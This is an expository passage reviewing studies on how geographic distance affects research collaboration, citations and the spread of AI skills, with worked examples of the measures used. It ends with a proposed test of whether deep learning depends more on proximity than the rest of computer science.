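Working in one place may affect what kind of research a team does, as well as how much. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2023.

They counted a paper as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it don't cite any of its references. For example, a paper is disruptive if six later papers cite it but none of its references, and four cite both. The idea is that a breakthrough replaces earlier work rather than adding to it as ordinary work does.

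| Share of papers that are disruptive | Team in one place | More than 600 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 28% | 22% |
| After adjustment | 20.4% | 19.5% |

Adjusting for field, period, team size, author and other factors removes most of the gap. The remaining difference of 0.9 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but it is small and gives little reason to move a laboratory.

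Papers by distant teams also receive more citations on average. The citation filter in the arXiv curves would therefore tend to favour these papers over those by teams that share a city. If proximity makes deep learning research more original but less cited, the filter would hide part of proximity's benefit.

Evidence on who does what within a team fits the idea of tacit knowledge better. Lin and colleagues collected author contribution statements from 89,575 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams but 51% in remote ones, while they were about as likely to perform experiments in either. A new idea is hard to write down, so it may be easier to develop in person.

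Scientists may also join distant teams for different reasons than they join nearby ones. A team that needs a specific kind of measurement will look far away for the right person, who will have little to do with the original idea. In that case, distance would be correlated with a narrower role without causing it.

Junior researchers may lose the most from remote collaboration. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation records conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the difference in citations hardly affected how often they did so. If students learn how to choose problems by working on them with experienced researchers, a city with many of them could keep its advantage even when everyone's code is public.

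### How far apart AI researchers work

In AI, too, researchers were less likely to write papers together if they worked farther apart. Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024) found this in *Proximity Matters*, a study of 45,738 publications from 2000 to 2019 that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning.

Toobaee and colleagues also measured how closely two researchers, i and j, were linked through shared co-authors:

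B = Σ (gᵢₖ × gⱼₖ) / nₖ

Here gᵢₖ is the number of papers that i wrote with a shared co-author k, gⱼₖ is the number that j wrote with k, and nₖ is the total number of papers k wrote. If k wrote ten papers, two with i and three with j, k adds 0.6 to the link between i and j. Shared contacts helped more when the researchers were far apart, so they can partly replace physical proximity, as Boschma argued.

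AI researchers have been collaborating over longer distances. In *Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between institutions that published together, using 1.58 million AI publications from 1950 to 2019. The average distance within countries rose from about 700 km in 1996 to 1,200 km in the 2010s. But the most frequent domestic partners were neighbours. From 2010 to 2019, Harvard and MIT, which are 2.6 km apart, produced 273 joint publications. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, less than a kilometre apart, produced 228.

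The most frequent international partners were Microsoft and the University of Science and Technology of China, with 367 joint publications. Tang and colleagues put them 9,401 km apart because they placed Microsoft in the United States, but Microsoft also has a large research laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft's 242 publications with Peking University count as collaborations over 8,717 km, although many of the authors may have worked in the same city.

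Even without such errors, longer distances would not distinguish AI from other fields, because Lin and colleagues found that the average distance between co-authors grew in every field, from under 100 km to nearly 1,000 km over about 60 years.

### Collaboration between countries

Countries collaborate less on AI when they are farther apart, according to *Internationalizing AI* (2021), which covers 1.29 million collaborative papers. They also collaborate less when their economies or scientific output differ more.

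In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to look for countries that work together more than their size would predict. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. These papers made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's, so France's tie with Tunisia was stronger relative to size.

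For each year, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks. Each country kept the same number of partner countries and the same number of collaborations, on average, but its partners were otherwise random. They then calculated

z = (observed collaborations − expected collaborations) / standard deviation

As a simplified example of how the expected number is calculated, suppose there are 10,000 papers, each by two countries, which makes 20,000 places to fill. Country A fills 4,000 of them and Country B fills 3,000. If countries were paired at random, A and B would share about 4,000 × 3,000 / 20,000 = 600 papers. If they actually share 500 and the standard deviation is 40, z is (500 − 600) / 40 = −2.5.

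Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its average z from 2017 to 2021 was above 2. The United States has significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has significant ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or places with strong historical links, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The United States and China write more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, but fewer than expected from the random networks.

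Distance may help explain China's ties with its neighbours. But the random networks do not account for distance, so they cannot separate the effect of proximity from that of a shared language, an alliance or a history of student exchanges. The former Soviet republics, for example, form a tight group, but they share a past as well as borders.

The changes over time are harder to attribute to distance, which has stayed the same. The shortfall in collaboration between China and the United States has become more significant since 2000, while Britain and Germany have shifted their collaboration towards the United States and away from China. Politics is a plausible reason, but the American government's investigations of researchers with Chinese links, from 2018 to 2022, came too late to explain a divergence that began in the 2000s.

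Rivalry may not explain all of the shortfall either. Most of the largest AI producers, including those in Europe, are diverging from each other. France and Germany are neighbours and close allies but have no significant tie by this measure. Perhaps large research countries attract so many smaller partners that they work with each other less than the random networks predict.

### AI jobs and the distance to research centres

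Hunt and colleagues tested whether AI skills spread more slowly to places far from research. They defined hotspots as the 31 American commuting zones with at least 1,000 publications on machine learning and neural networks by 2006. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly demand for AI skills grew in 722 commuting zones.

AI's share of job advertisements grew more slowly farther from a hotspot. In the median case, the share rose by 94 advertisements per 100,000 over seven years. With an extra 200 km to the nearest hotspot, the rise was about 16 advertisements per 100,000 smaller, or 17%. Hunt and colleagues accounted for each zone's own AI research, its population and its distance from large cities, but places near hotspots may still differ in other ways.

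The effect in percentage points was largest for computer and mathematical researchers, so distance seems to slow research as well as its applications. Evidence that distance slows the adoption of existing AI tools was mixed. The effect could help explain the gap between deep learning and computer science only if it were also larger for AI jobs than for other computing jobs.

Travel time and time zones made no difference once Hunt and colleagues accounted for distance, so difficulty in meeting or calling is probably not the reason distance matters. This does not contradict the study of cheaper flights, which measured joint papers rather than hiring. Links between offices of the same company did not explain the effect of distance either.

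State borders explained about a fifth of it. Americans are three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to one equally far away in another state. If skilled workers carry tacit knowledge with them, a border that discourages them from moving would also slow the spread of that knowledge. But accounting for past migration did not remove the effect of borders, possibly because the migration data were too coarse.

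Distance from research papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from patents. But in another version of the study, Hunt and colleagues reported that distance mattered more when patents made up a larger share of a hotspot's publications. The evidence for an overall effect of distance is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between papers and patents.

### Citations between near and distant places

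In research generally, distance reduces citations mostly within countries. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2020), in *The role of geographic proximity in knowledge diffusion*, used a gravity model, which predicts citations between two places from their sizes and the distance between them. Distance had a significant effect within a country, a smaller effect within a continent and no effect between continents.

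If the same is true of deep learning, distance could help concentrate research in certain cities but explain little of why China and the United States lead. A researcher in Brazil could build on work from Beijing about as easily as on work from London. Comparisons between countries would also miss most of the effect of distance.

Citations between AI patents are mostly domestic, according to Stanford HAI. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. American patents often cite Chinese ones, but the reverse is much less common. Distance cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Part of the difference may arise because American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of.

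AI patents usually receive their first citation within two or three years. Only 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32% to 44% elsewhere. American inventions may spread faster, but the gap could also arise because American patents cite more work, especially domestic work. Stanford HAI does not compare AI patents with other computing patents, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether AI knowledge travels unusually slowly.

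### Conferences as temporary proximity

Conferences let people meet for a few days without relocating. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had 26,380 attendees in 2025, and the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 combined. These figures include online participants, so they overstate how many people met in person.

Even short meetings can lead to collaboration. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 90-minute information-sharing session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Hunt and colleagues cite evidence that companies learn about academic research at conferences.

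Conferences suggest that meeting in person is valuable but that collaborators do not need to live in the same city. A researcher in a small department can meet future collaborators at NeurIPS and work with them remotely for the rest of the year. Conferences are also unlikely to explain the difference in geographic concentration between deep learning and computer science, because most of computer science relies on them too.

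Large conferences often change city, so an analyst could test whether local researchers form more long-distance collaborations after a conference comes to their city than researchers in similar cities do. If a week of contact is enough to start such collaborations, a permanent cluster has less of an advantage.

### A direct test for deep learning

No published study appears to have compared the distances over which deep learning researchers collaborate and cite one another with those in the rest of computer science. This comparison would be the most important test of the complexity explanation. An analyst could make it using OpenAlex and the addresses printed on company papers.

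The analyst would match each deep learning paper with other computer science papers from the same year and with the same number of authors. For each group, the next step is to calculate

R = share of co-author pairs in the same city / share expected if partners were random

The random partners should come from the same field and year, so that R accounts for the field's geographic concentration. If deep learning depends more on proximity than computer science does, R should be higher for deep learning.

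For citations, the analyst would pair each paper with later papers that cite it and with others on the same narrow topic that do not. The model could be

log odds of a citation = a − β ln(d) − δL ln(d)

where d is the distance between the papers' authors, and L is 1 for deep learning and 0 for other subjects. The complexity explanation predicts that δ is above zero, unless deep learning is past the point at which proximity helps most. If β is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, making the distance ten times as long cuts the odds of a citation by 21% in other subjects and 29% in deep learning. Authors in the same building need a separate category, because the distance between them is zero. *Knowledge spillovers* (2021), which models citations and distance discipline by discipline in Italy, is a useful precedent.

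If deep learning is complex, it may need larger teams, and matching on team size would then remove part of the effect. The analyst should therefore run the comparison both with and without this matching. If deep learning collaborations are more local only without it, team size would account for the difference. If they are more local in both comparisons, deep learning researchers would seem to need to be near their collaborators more than database researchers do.
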